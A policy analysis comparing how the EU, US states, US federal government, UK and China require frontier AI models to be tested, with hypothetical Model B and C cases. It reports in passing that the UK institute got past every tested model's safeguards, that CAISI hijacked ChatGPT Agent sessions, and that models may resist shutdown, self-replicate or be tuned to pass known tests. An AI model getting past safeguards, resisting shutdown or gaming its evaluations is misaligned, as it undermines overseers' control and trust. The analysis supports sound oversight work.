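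The framework lists four groups of risk for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The groups are misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. An appendix covers how to manage these risks. A separate part on cyberattacks covers attacks by people who direct a model in plain language, as well as attacks that agents begin on their own while pursuing a legitimate task, which are the only kind of the two that SB 53 covers.

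Version 2.0, released in September 2025, warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI systems to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that one proposed countermeasure was to keep sensitive material in these fields out of training data. Version 3.0 builds on that text and calls for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

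The main change from version 2.0 to version 3.0 is the attention to agents. Wen notes that version 3.0 gives agents and embodied AI, such as robots, their own categories because their actions can now cause harm in the physical world. Version 2.0 introduced a system for grading risks by a service's use, scale and level of intelligence. Version 3.0 puts more weight on matching safeguards to the grade, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

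Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, told the same outlet that assessment should combine companies' own tests, outside verification and regulators' spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China still lacked routine specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

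### The lists side by side

In the table, "required" applies to Code signatories in the EU, large frontier developers in the US states, and the filing assessment in China. "If systemic" marks a danger that an EU signatory must evaluate only if its own search identifies it as a systemic risk. "Recommended" means recommended by the Chinese framework. The UK and the US federal government don't give developers a mandatory list of dangers to test for.

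| Danger | EU Code | US state laws | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Required | Required | Recommended (version 2.0) |
| Cyberattack by a model acting alone | Required | Required | Recommended |
| Help for human cyberattackers | Required | Absent | Recommended |
| Loss of control | Required | Required | Recommended |
| Serious crime by a model acting alone | If systemic | Required | Absent from the filing standard |
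| Harmful manipulation | Required | Absent | Recommended for embodied AI |
| Hijacked agents and misused permissions | If systemic | Absent | Recommended |
| Prohibited political content | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Discrimination | If systemic | Absent | Required |
| Commercial violations | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Violations of privacy and other personal rights | If systemic | Absent | Required |

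### Two tests that only one regime requires

Suppose the developer of Model B plans to release it in the EU and California. To test for harmful manipulation, the developer might recruit 1,000 adults and ask for their views on a proposed local tax. Half then discuss the tax with Model B, which has a short profile of each person and instructions to persuade them. The other half discuss something unrelated. Everyone answers the original question again straight afterwards and a month later, and then the testers explain the experiment.

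If the first group's views shift much further than the second group's, the developer has evidence that the model can persuade. A third group that talks to human campaigners would show whether the effect is unusual. The Code does not prescribe this design, but its definition of manipulation emphasises personalised targeting and conversations with many turns. A small shift would not show what the model could do over several months, or to a minister rather than a volunteer.

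SB 53 does not require this study, because changing people's opinions is not one of its three kinds of conduct. If Model B's messages set off a riot that killed 60 people, the deaths would pass the threshold, but the cause would fall outside the definition. The definition would cover fraud if the model, acting unsupervised, persuaded a bank's staff to transfer more than $1 billion, because that would be theft by false pretences. The developer could use some of its findings on persuasion to assess that risk, but it would run the tax experiment itself to meet the EU's requirements.

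The political-content test applies to Model C, the developer's public chatbot in China. For just one category, incitement to subvert state power, the standard's reference method calls for at least 50 questions in the main bank and another 20 in a bank of questions the model should refuse. A tester might ask the chatbot, in every language it supports, for a leaflet urging people to overthrow the government. If the chatbot also makes images, the tester might then ask for a poster.

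A further bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by refusing everything political. Model C would have to refuse the leaflet but explain how the National People's Congress works. The standard sets pass rates for these tests, and providers must update the question banks at least once a month.

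Neither the EU nor the US states require anything similar. In the EU, restricting what a model says could itself be a risk, because a Code signatory considers freedom of expression and information, among other interests, when it looks for further risks. If the developer trained Model B to avoid criticism of the Chinese government and sold that version in Europe, it would have to consider whether the training created a risk there.

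### Whether the lists address different problems

These two cases support the view that the Chinese and Western lists address different problems. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Chinese assessors check what the public will see, while EU and US assessors check what a model could do or help someone do. A refusal is the right answer to a question in China's bank of forbidden questions, but in a capability test it may make a model look less capable than it is. In its chapter, the European Commission therefore expects evaluators to have the resources to find and fix such refusals.

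Official priorities also appear to differ. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, while the American debate focuses on whether it could threaten humanity. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

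But the Western lists differ on discrimination, privacy and hateful content. EU signatories have to consider all three when they look for further risks. SB 53 leaves them out, so on these subjects the EU's list is closer to China's than to California's.

Chinese research and policy have also moved towards frontier dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses models for cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. All five fit within the EU's four named risks, since the Code's definition of loss of control mentions deception, self-replication and models that improve other models.

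Official statements followed in May 2026, when the CAC and two other central bodies issued a policy document on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contrasts the document with the earlier emphasis on filing and content moderation. In a July speech, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), President Xi Jinping called for China to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". By September, the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

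The case for convergence is strong when it comes to Chinese officials' and researchers' concerns, but much weaker for the tests providers must run. A provider can still work through all 31 risks in the filing standard without testing whether its model could help build a biological weapon or resist being shut down. That could change fairly quickly. TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the first framework four months after that framework came out, and it invited organisations to help draft a standard on risk grading ten days after version 2.0. The US states have made no comparable move towards China's content categories.

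### Testing only the shared dangers

The EU, US and Chinese lists of required tests have no named danger in common. If China's guidance is included, they share three: weapons, cyberattack by a model acting alone, and loss of control. A developer short of time may be tempted to test only the shared dangers.

Suppose Model B's developer tests only for those dangers. It has covered most of the dangers listed in SB 53, but not theft, extortion or violence by a model acting alone. In the EU, it has not followed the Code, because it skipped manipulation, help for human hackers and the search for further risks. In China, it cannot complete the assessment for a public chatbot, because it has no test results on content.

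The wording of a shared danger can also leave a gap in testing. Model B might fail to break into a simulated company network on its own, yet help a moderately skilled person do so in an afternoon. A developer that tested only for autonomous attacks could truthfully state in its US transparency report that the model failed, and neither the developer nor the report's readers would learn that the model was already useful to criminals.

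## What a test result has to show

China's filing standard sets the pass rates that test results must meet. In the EU and the US states, developers mostly decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, but they must follow a written procedure to do so. A signatory of the EU's Code must also hold back a model that fails the signatory's own criteria.

### Following a procedure and passing a test

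EU rules require car tyres to have at least 1.6 millimetres of tread, which an inspector can check in seconds with a gauge. A legislature could instead require a haulage firm to write a tyre policy and follow it. The firm would then break the law if it skipped an inspection its policy called for, even if its tyres were good, and it could comply with worn tyres if the policy allowed them.

A law can also limit the outcome without setting a numerical threshold, for instance by banning the release of any model that poses an "unreasonable risk". A developer could follow every step of its procedure and still break such a ban. There is no measure of unreasonable risk, so a court or regulator would have to judge each case. Legislators in California and New York voted for such bans, but neither is in force.

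### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The Act gives no score at which a model becomes too dangerous, but a provider can still fail to comply because of its testing method. A provider that relied on an old multiple-choice quiz while its rivals ran trials with human novices would struggle to call its testing state of the art, even if its model was harmless.

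Under the Code's procedure, each signatory chooses its own measurable risk levels, called "tiers". For each of the four named risks, at least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In its framework, the signatory must outline the safeguards for each tier, estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far, and justify why this method keeps the risks acceptable.

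Model B's developer might measure biological risk with the novice experiment described earlier, which uses harmless stand-in problems. It could put a model in tier 1 if the model raises novices' success rate by less than 10 percentage points, in tier 2 for a gain of 10 to 30 points, and in tier 3 above that. It might then decide never to release a tier 3 model without much stronger safeguards.

The developer also has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and costs, or a word such as "moderate". The developer then adds a safety margin, because testing may have missed some of what the model can do, the model may improve after the assessment, and users may bypass the safeguards. With a margin of 10 points, a measured gain of 25 points counts as 35 and moves the model from tier 2 to tier 3. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin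 but does not set its size.

A signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold the model, restrict access or withdraw a model already on the market, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. When it releases the model, it must justify the decision in detail in its model report and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

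The AI Office can challenge a signatory that sets lenient criteria. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states in its objectives that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But the AI Office would have to base its challenge on general words such as "appropriate", because neither the Code nor the Act contains a figure to compare the signatory's criteria with.

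### The US states

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it applies as a result, but lets the developer choose both (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). New York and Illinois take the same approach.

The casualty and damage figures in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk only identify the dangers a developer has to assess. A developer that concluded its model posed a catastrophic risk could still release it without breaking the law, provided it followed its framework and described the risk truthfully.

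The wording of a developer's framework matters a great deal. If a developer promised not to release a tier 3 model until outside testers had tried and failed to get past its filters, the state could seek a penalty for breaking that promise. If it promised only that senior managers would weigh the risks, it might comply just by holding a meeting.

#### The stricter rules that legislators dropped

Goodwin describes SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, as a stricter version of SB 53. Besides its shutdown requirement, the bill would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to stop their models from posing unreasonable risks of such harm. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

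New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the original RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* (2025) calls this perhaps the most significant of the amendments' changes.

Either ban would have let the state's Attorney General challenge a release even if the developer had followed its own procedures. Under the laws as enacted, the Attorney General has to find a broken promise, a missing document or report, or a false statement. The bans' weakness was that nobody had settled how much risk was unreasonable, so a developer might have learned the answer only in court, perhaps after a disaster. The enacted laws are easier to comply with, but they offer no remedy if a developer truthfully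 publishes a low standard and meets it.

### China's filing standard

GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's standard for generative AI services, has a far more specific test method than the other regimes. The provider begins by preparing four tools:

- a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week, with at least 200 for each risk in the "socialist core values" group and 100 for each kind of discrimination;
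- the main question bank described earlier, with written rules for recognising each of the 31 risks in an answer;
- the two refusal banks, one of questions that the model should refuse and one of questions that it should answer, with at least 500 in each;
- software classifiers that recognise the 31 risks.

The checks then cover both the training data and the model's answers.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
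|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample of no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
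| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

For the manual check, the assessor puts at least 1,000 questions, drawn at random from the main bank, to the model. People read the answers, and any answer that contains one of the 31 risks fails. The software check uses keywords and classifiers instead of readers. For the refusal tests, the assessor draws at least 300 questions from a bank the model should refuse and at least 300 from a bank it should answer. With samples of exactly 300, the model must refuse at least 285 of the first and at most 15 of the second. A good score on one test cannot make up for a poor score on another.

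The standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing. The test therefore leaves out the filters that would stop many bad answers before the public saw them, so the 90% pass mark is less lax than it may look in a country that controls speech so tightly.

The standard also includes procedural duties. Assessors look at how the provider trained the people who label its data, whether it checks the model for backdoors, and whether it repeats the safety assessment after important updates.

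#### What the samples can miss

Suppose 89% of a model's answers to questions of this kind are acceptable, just short of the 90% pass mark. In a random sample of 1,000 answers, the expected number of acceptable ones is 890, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 9.9. The model needs 900 to pass, roughly one standard deviation above the average, and the binomial distribution gives it about a 17% chance of doing so. A model with a true rate of 91% fails about 12% of the time, while a model at 85% almost never passes.

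The software check makes a lucky pass less likely. If the two checks were equally strict and used independent samples, the 89% model would pass both about 3% of the time. If they covered the same answers and gave the same result for each one, the chance would stay at 17%. A larger sample would help more. With 10,000 questions, the chance of passing the hand check would fall below 0.1%, but people would have to read ten times as many answers.

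Repeated attempts, by contrast, make the test easier to pass. A provider that drew five fresh samples for the hand check and kept only the best would pass about 60% of the time with the same 89% model.

The averages also hide failures on a single subject. A refusal bank of 500 questions might include only 20 on terrorism, the minimum for one risk. A model that answered all 20 and correctly refused the other 480 would have a refusal rate of 96%. A sample of 300 questions would include 12 on terrorism on average, and the standard allows 15 failures, so the model would usually pass.

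### One finding under each regime

Suppose Model B's developer now runs its experiment on 100 people with no laboratory training. Those using a search engine solve 25% of the stand-in problems, and those using Model B solve 50%. The developer concludes that Model B gives novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon.

In the EU, the gain of 25 points, plus the 10-point safety margin, puts Model B in tier 3. If the developer has signed the Code, it must hold the model back while it adds safeguards, such as filtering dangerous biology questions or limiting access to vetted laboratories. The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attacks, including attempts to remove them by further training, which is very hard if anyone can download the model's weights. The developer then repeats the assessment. If novices now do little better with Model B than with a search engine, and testers can't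 get past the filters, the developer may release the model and explain its reasons in the model report.

If the developer had set tier 3 at a gain of 50 points, Model B would have stayed in tier 2 and might have needed no extra safeguards. The AI Office could question that threshold. A developer that has not signed the Code doesn't have to use tiers, but it still has to mitigate the risk.

In California, the developer compares the result with its own framework. If the framework contains the same tiers and the same promise, the developer must withhold Model B there too. If the framework requires only a review by senior managers, the developer may release the model afterwards. Either way, the developer must summarise the assessment in its transparency report, and SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, the Attorney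 General could also have argued that releasing a model with this result was unreasonable, and strong safeguards would probably have been the developer's best defence.

To offer Model B as a public chatbot in China, the developer would need to file the service, but the standard has no test that covers this finding. Even if the developer added a few biological questions under terrorism, Model B could answer all of them dangerously and still pass. The CAC might object if it learned of the experiment's result, since the Interim Measures prohibit content that endangers national security.

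In Britain, the AI Security Institute might make the finding itself and urge the developer to wait, but it could not require a delay. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes the institute as increasingly a technical partner to industry. In the US federal government, no single institution is clearly responsible for release decisions, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). The classified evaluations under the June 2026 executive order focus on cyber capabilities, not biology.

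### Fixed pass marks or the developer's own

A fixed pass mark is useful mainly because outsiders can check whether a model meets it. A Chinese regulator can put its own 1,000 questions to a chatbot and count the bad answers. An EU official who doubts a developer's "moderate" risk score has to work through the developer's reasoning, and two competent reviewers may disagree about it. Fixed marks also treat competitors alike, whereas two US developers with equally dangerous models can face different limits because they wrote different frameworks.

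Providers can train a model to pass a known test. China's standard allows providers to prepare their own banks of test questions, use them to improve a model, and then test it again. A model tuned this way may do well on the bank but badly on the same requests in different words. Using questions the provider has never seen would make the result more convincing.

Fixed rules also go out of date. As Soder and Prović explain, regulators of fast-moving technology risk writing rules so specific that they are obsolete before they take effect, or so vague that companies don't know how to comply. The monthly updates to China's question banks can keep up with new events and slang, but the list of 31 risks and the pass rates change only when officials revise the standard. A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities would be even harder to set. Nobody knows how large a gain on a set of stand-in problems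 corresponds to a real attack, and developers keep having to replace tests that have become too easy for their models.

A developer can update its own procedure much faster, but can also weaken it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic cited collective action problems, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. METR's policy director worried that abandoning clear-cut thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step is alarming enough to make anyone stop. SB 53 was already in force, but it also lets a developer revise its statutory framework, provided it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

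Even so, a law requiring frameworks at least gives the public a document to criticise and lets the state enforce what companies promise in it. Under the voluntary Seoul commitments, companies promised to publish a framework and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework.

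Pass marks seem best suited to things assessors can count, such as refusals. For risks from weapons and loss of control, developers need to be able to change their tests as models improve, but someone outside the company should be able to reject a standard that is too low. Of the four regimes, the EU's comes closest to this. Its success will depend on whether the AI Office is willing to overrule companies that know far more about their models than it does.

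### Whether China should require safety frameworks

ChinAI (2026), a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law who heads its AI law institute. According to Zhang, China's current rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

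In an April 2026 article for *China Daily*, Zhang defended small, fast and targeted rules over a single grand design, and presented them as part of a transition to a more comprehensive AI law. That month, the science and industry ministries and eight other departments issued trial measures on ethics review for AI, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026). The measures add some official structure to the reliance on researchers' ethics. But researchers can report only the dangers they have looked for, so a company that never runs an experiment like the one on Model B may have nothing to report.

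James Zhang and colleagues, researchers mostly at Chinese universities, propose adding two requirements for registration. The provider would have to keep a safety framework that names several capability thresholds beyond its current model's level and the safeguards it will add at each one. The model would also have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, perhaps the Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing set. Regulators could let developers choose their own thresholds, as SB 53 does, or require particular safeguards at fixed thresholds.

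The proposal has a precedent in China. The February 2024 version of the security requirements included an instruction that providers pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard's list of risks includes no equivalent.

Chinese testers also have some relevant experience. In 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu by risk. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, though ChinAI points out that CAICT reports most of its results anonymously. One of CAICT's concerns was how often people without professional skills succeeded in producing complete attack code. Model B's developer asked a similar question about biology.

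James Zhang's group acknowledges that safety frameworks work best against dangers people can anticipate and measure, and that they depend on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their word. Its proposal would also exempt internal use, because the filing system does. The group also suggests putting the duty directly into a future national AI law, which could close that gap if the law were broad enough.

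## Who carries out the tests

Wherever the law requires testing, the developer's own staff do most of it. They have the model before anyone else and know how to get the best performance out of it. But their employer usually wants to release the model, so legislators have looked for ways to involve outsiders.

An external evaluator is independent of the developer and examines the model itself. An auditor checks whether the developer followed the required procedures. A state body can also test a model, under a legal power or by agreement. In the experiment described earlier, Model B doubled novices' success on stand-in biology problems. An external evaluator would recruit its own novices and repeat the trial. An auditor would look for records showing that the developer ran the trial on the schedule set in its framework. A government institute might use intelligence about real weapons programmes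 to set different problems.

| Regime | Developer | External evaluator | Auditor | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Required | Required of Code signatories, with two exceptions | No compliance audit required | AI Office may evaluate a model |
| California and New York | Required in effect for large frontier developers | Optional, but the developer must disclose any involvement | Not required | No testing of models |
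| Illinois | As in California | As in California | Required every year from 2028 | No testing of models |
| US federal government | No duty | No duty | No duty | By agreement |
| United Kingdom | No duty | No duty | No duty | By agreement |
| China | Required for filing | May do the provider's assessment for it | Not required | Regulator tests the service during filing |

### External evaluation under the EU Code

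The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them but doesn't require them to involve outsiders. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories must have independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to their own staff. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers, so the evaluators would have few clients.

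An evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and good information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees. To count as independent, it must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory and be free to reach its own conclusions. The Code does not forbid fees or specify what share of an evaluator's income may come from the signatory. A firm that earned 60% of its income from Model B's developer would struggle to call itself independent, but one that earned 5% probably could.

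#### Access and time

A tester who can only type questions into the finished product may learn little about what the underlying model can do, because the product refuses dangerous requests. The Code therefore calls for access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Testers may also need the model's written reasoning and its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The signatory can restrict this access to protect the model from theft.

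Evaluators must also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. Suppose an outside firm repeats the novice trial on Model B with 100 people and can supervise ten a day. The trial takes ten days, leaving ten to adapt the problems, fix faults and analyse the answers. If the developer changes the model halfway through, the firm has no time to start again.

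The signatory may not store or analyse the questions and answers from these tests without the evaluator's permission. Otherwise, it could train the model to do well on those questions, and the evaluator would have to write new ones for the next model.

#### The two exceptions

A signatory can omit external evaluation for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must know the reference model well, and that model must either have been through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The new model must not present materially different ways of causing harm, score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, or have any known feature that would materially increase the risk.

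Suppose Model B has completed the full process, and its developer then makes a cheaper version that is worse at biology but better at finding software flaws. The developer could skip external testing for biological weapons but would probably need it for cyber offence. On the natural reading, the cheaper version could not serve as a reference for biology, because it skipped part of the process. This prevents a developer from avoiding external testing by releasing a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last.

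One weakness of the exception is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having been externally evaluated, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This should matter little for new frontier models, which are much more capable than those from mid-2025.

The second exception applies when a signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose a model raises novices' success by 18 percentage points. With a 10-point safety margin, it counts as 28 and stays in tier 2 of the tiers described earlier. If the developer widens the margin to 15 points because no outsider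 has checked the result, the model counts as 33 and moves into tier 3.

A developer could also make failure more likely by offering a low fee or unattractive terms. It has to justify to the AI Office its use of the exception, and the Office could ask what the developer offered and whom it approached.

#### Testing after release

After release, the signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. METR reads the Code as calling for external evaluation of a developer's most capable models at least every six months.

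A signatory may not sue researchers or cut off their access for publishing what they find when testing a released model under these terms, provided they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. Its disclosure policy can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless publishing would, for example, materially increase the risk. These researchers can speak more freely than those who see a model before release, but by the time they find a problem, the public may have been using the model for weeks.

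### Disclosure in California and New York

California and New York let a large frontier developer do all its testing itself. Its framework must describe its approach to using third parties. Each transparency report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer could comply by reporting that there were none.

Earlier versions of both laws went further. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required third parties to audit developers' risk assessments and safeguards. Its successor, SB 53, gained an annual audit requirement in July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Auditors would have checked whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The committee postponed the requirement until 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

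The audit requirement had been removed by September. A later analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists its removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns".

The final law also dropped disclosure requirements that may matter as much. The July bill would have required a developer to disclose how much time and access it gave outside testers, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could do or say. If a firm had three days with Model B and signed a contract that banned it from publishing, the developer would have had to include both facts in its transparency report, whereas the final law lets it summarise the firm's involvement without mentioning either.

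The July bill would also have banned contracts that stopped a firm hired to assess catastrophic risk from taking certain concerns to the Attorney General. The final version removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. SB 53 therefore protects an employee responsible for managing these risks who reports a serious danger to the state, but not an outside tester who reports the same danger.

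In New York, the original RAISE bill would have required developers to retain third-party auditors to verify compliance and report annually to the Attorney General. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill in June 2025, after concerns about its cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). Within days of the vote, the expert group advising California's governor published its final report, which recommended third-party assessment. Neither state's final law required an audit, and MultiState expected safety advocates to keep pressing for one (*New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

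Cost is a weak objection for companies with revenue above $500 million a year. The shortage of competent auditors was a better reason for delay, though California's draft had already allowed more than four years to address it.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois has revived the idea of required independent audits, with a much shorter preparation period of about eighteen months. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual audit as the state's significant step beyond California and New York. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the duty applies.

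The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. It must not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the audit's findings. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits.

The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but it can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises, make no copies and sign a confidentiality agreement. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency reports. It also explains any material departures, recommends corrections and assesses the developer's internal controls.

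METR calls this a procedural audit because the statute does not direct the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. Suppose Model B's developer promises in its framework to run a trial with at least 100 novices before release, and not to release a tier 3 model until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its filters. The auditor can check how many people took part, whether staff calculated the tier correctly and whether the outside tests took place. It would find a serious breach if the developer had tested 40 people and reported 100.

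It would be much less likely to find that the problems were too easy. If the framework set no difficulty level for them, the developer could follow it exactly and still get a misleading result. A vague framework is also easier to comply with than a detailed one, which gives developers another reason to promise little.

The Illinois audit is still useful because an outsider will check every year whether a developer followed its framework, and the Attorney General will receive a redacted copy of the report. California and New York don't require such an audit, so their attorneys general may never find out that a developer ignored its framework.

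### California's approved verifiers

In September 2026, California enacted SB 813, a step towards creating the auditors it had thought were missing a year earlier. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge the developer market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for conflicts of interest, poor security or misleading reports.

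The scheme is voluntary, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. Developers may still have a legal reason to take part, because a court hearing a claim that an AI model caused harm must treat an audit performed to an identified standard as relevant but not conclusive.

A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with more compulsory audits. She also said that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. This is a difficulty for Illinois, where each auditor will have to work from a framework that the developer wrote.

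OpenAI called the Californian laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a discussion draft that would have CAISI license outside auditors. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) considers that draft more onerous than the EU's approach, in which manufacturers may declare their own products compliant. The comparison fits the AI Act's product rules better than its rules for frontier models, since Code signatories already need external evaluators.

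### Government testing by agreement

#### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether they show signs that people could lose control of them, and whether their safeguards are weak. The developer decides how much access to give the institute. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had provided versions of its models without the usual refusals, prototypes of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. Few private evaluators have had that much access.

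In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some safeguards had become much harder to defeat. Its testers needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting biological misuse answers from one model, and more than seven hours to find one for another model released six months later.

In April 2026, the institute published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

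The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not made them law.

#### CAISI

CAISI does similar work in the United States. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute.

In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the model, CAISI's testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Both CAISI and OpenAI wanted the flaws fixed, but the agreements would be harder to maintain if CAISI found a danger that only a long delay could remove.

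Once a model's weights are public, CAISI can test it without the developer's agreement. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it had run on its own servers. A developer that keeps its weights private can stop government testers from seeing a model before release.

#### The executive order of June 2026

The order of 2 June 2026 gave the security agencies a larger role. It directed them to develop, within 60 days (by 1 August), a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary process for examining models before release. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the director of the National Security Agency decides, in consultation with other agencies, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

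A developer can ask whether a model in development would be covered, give the government early access to it for a limited period, and help choose the trusted partners who receive it next. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

There is good reason for the secrecy, since a public list of the hardest cyber tests would help developers train for them and might help attackers too. But it also makes the tester hard to check. The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities, sets no deadline for answering developers and provides for sharing results with them only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini warns that a developer will have few ways to challenge a designation. The public will have even less information to judge whether the benchmark identifies the right models.

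The process may also be less voluntary than it looks. Wilson Sonsini points out that the president can still demand information from companies on national security grounds, as the Biden administration did under the Defense Production Act. A covered model would be a strong candidate for export controls too. A developer that expects to need the government's goodwill therefore has reasons to cooperate that the order does not mention.

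### State testing in China

China is the only one of the four jurisdictions where a public authority routinely tests a service before the public can use it. During filing, the provider of a public chatbot either assesses the service itself or hires an outside institution to do so. The regulator then puts its own questions to the service through a test account. For Model C, officials might reword some of the developer's questions about subversion, or ask about an event that happened after the developer wrote its question bank.

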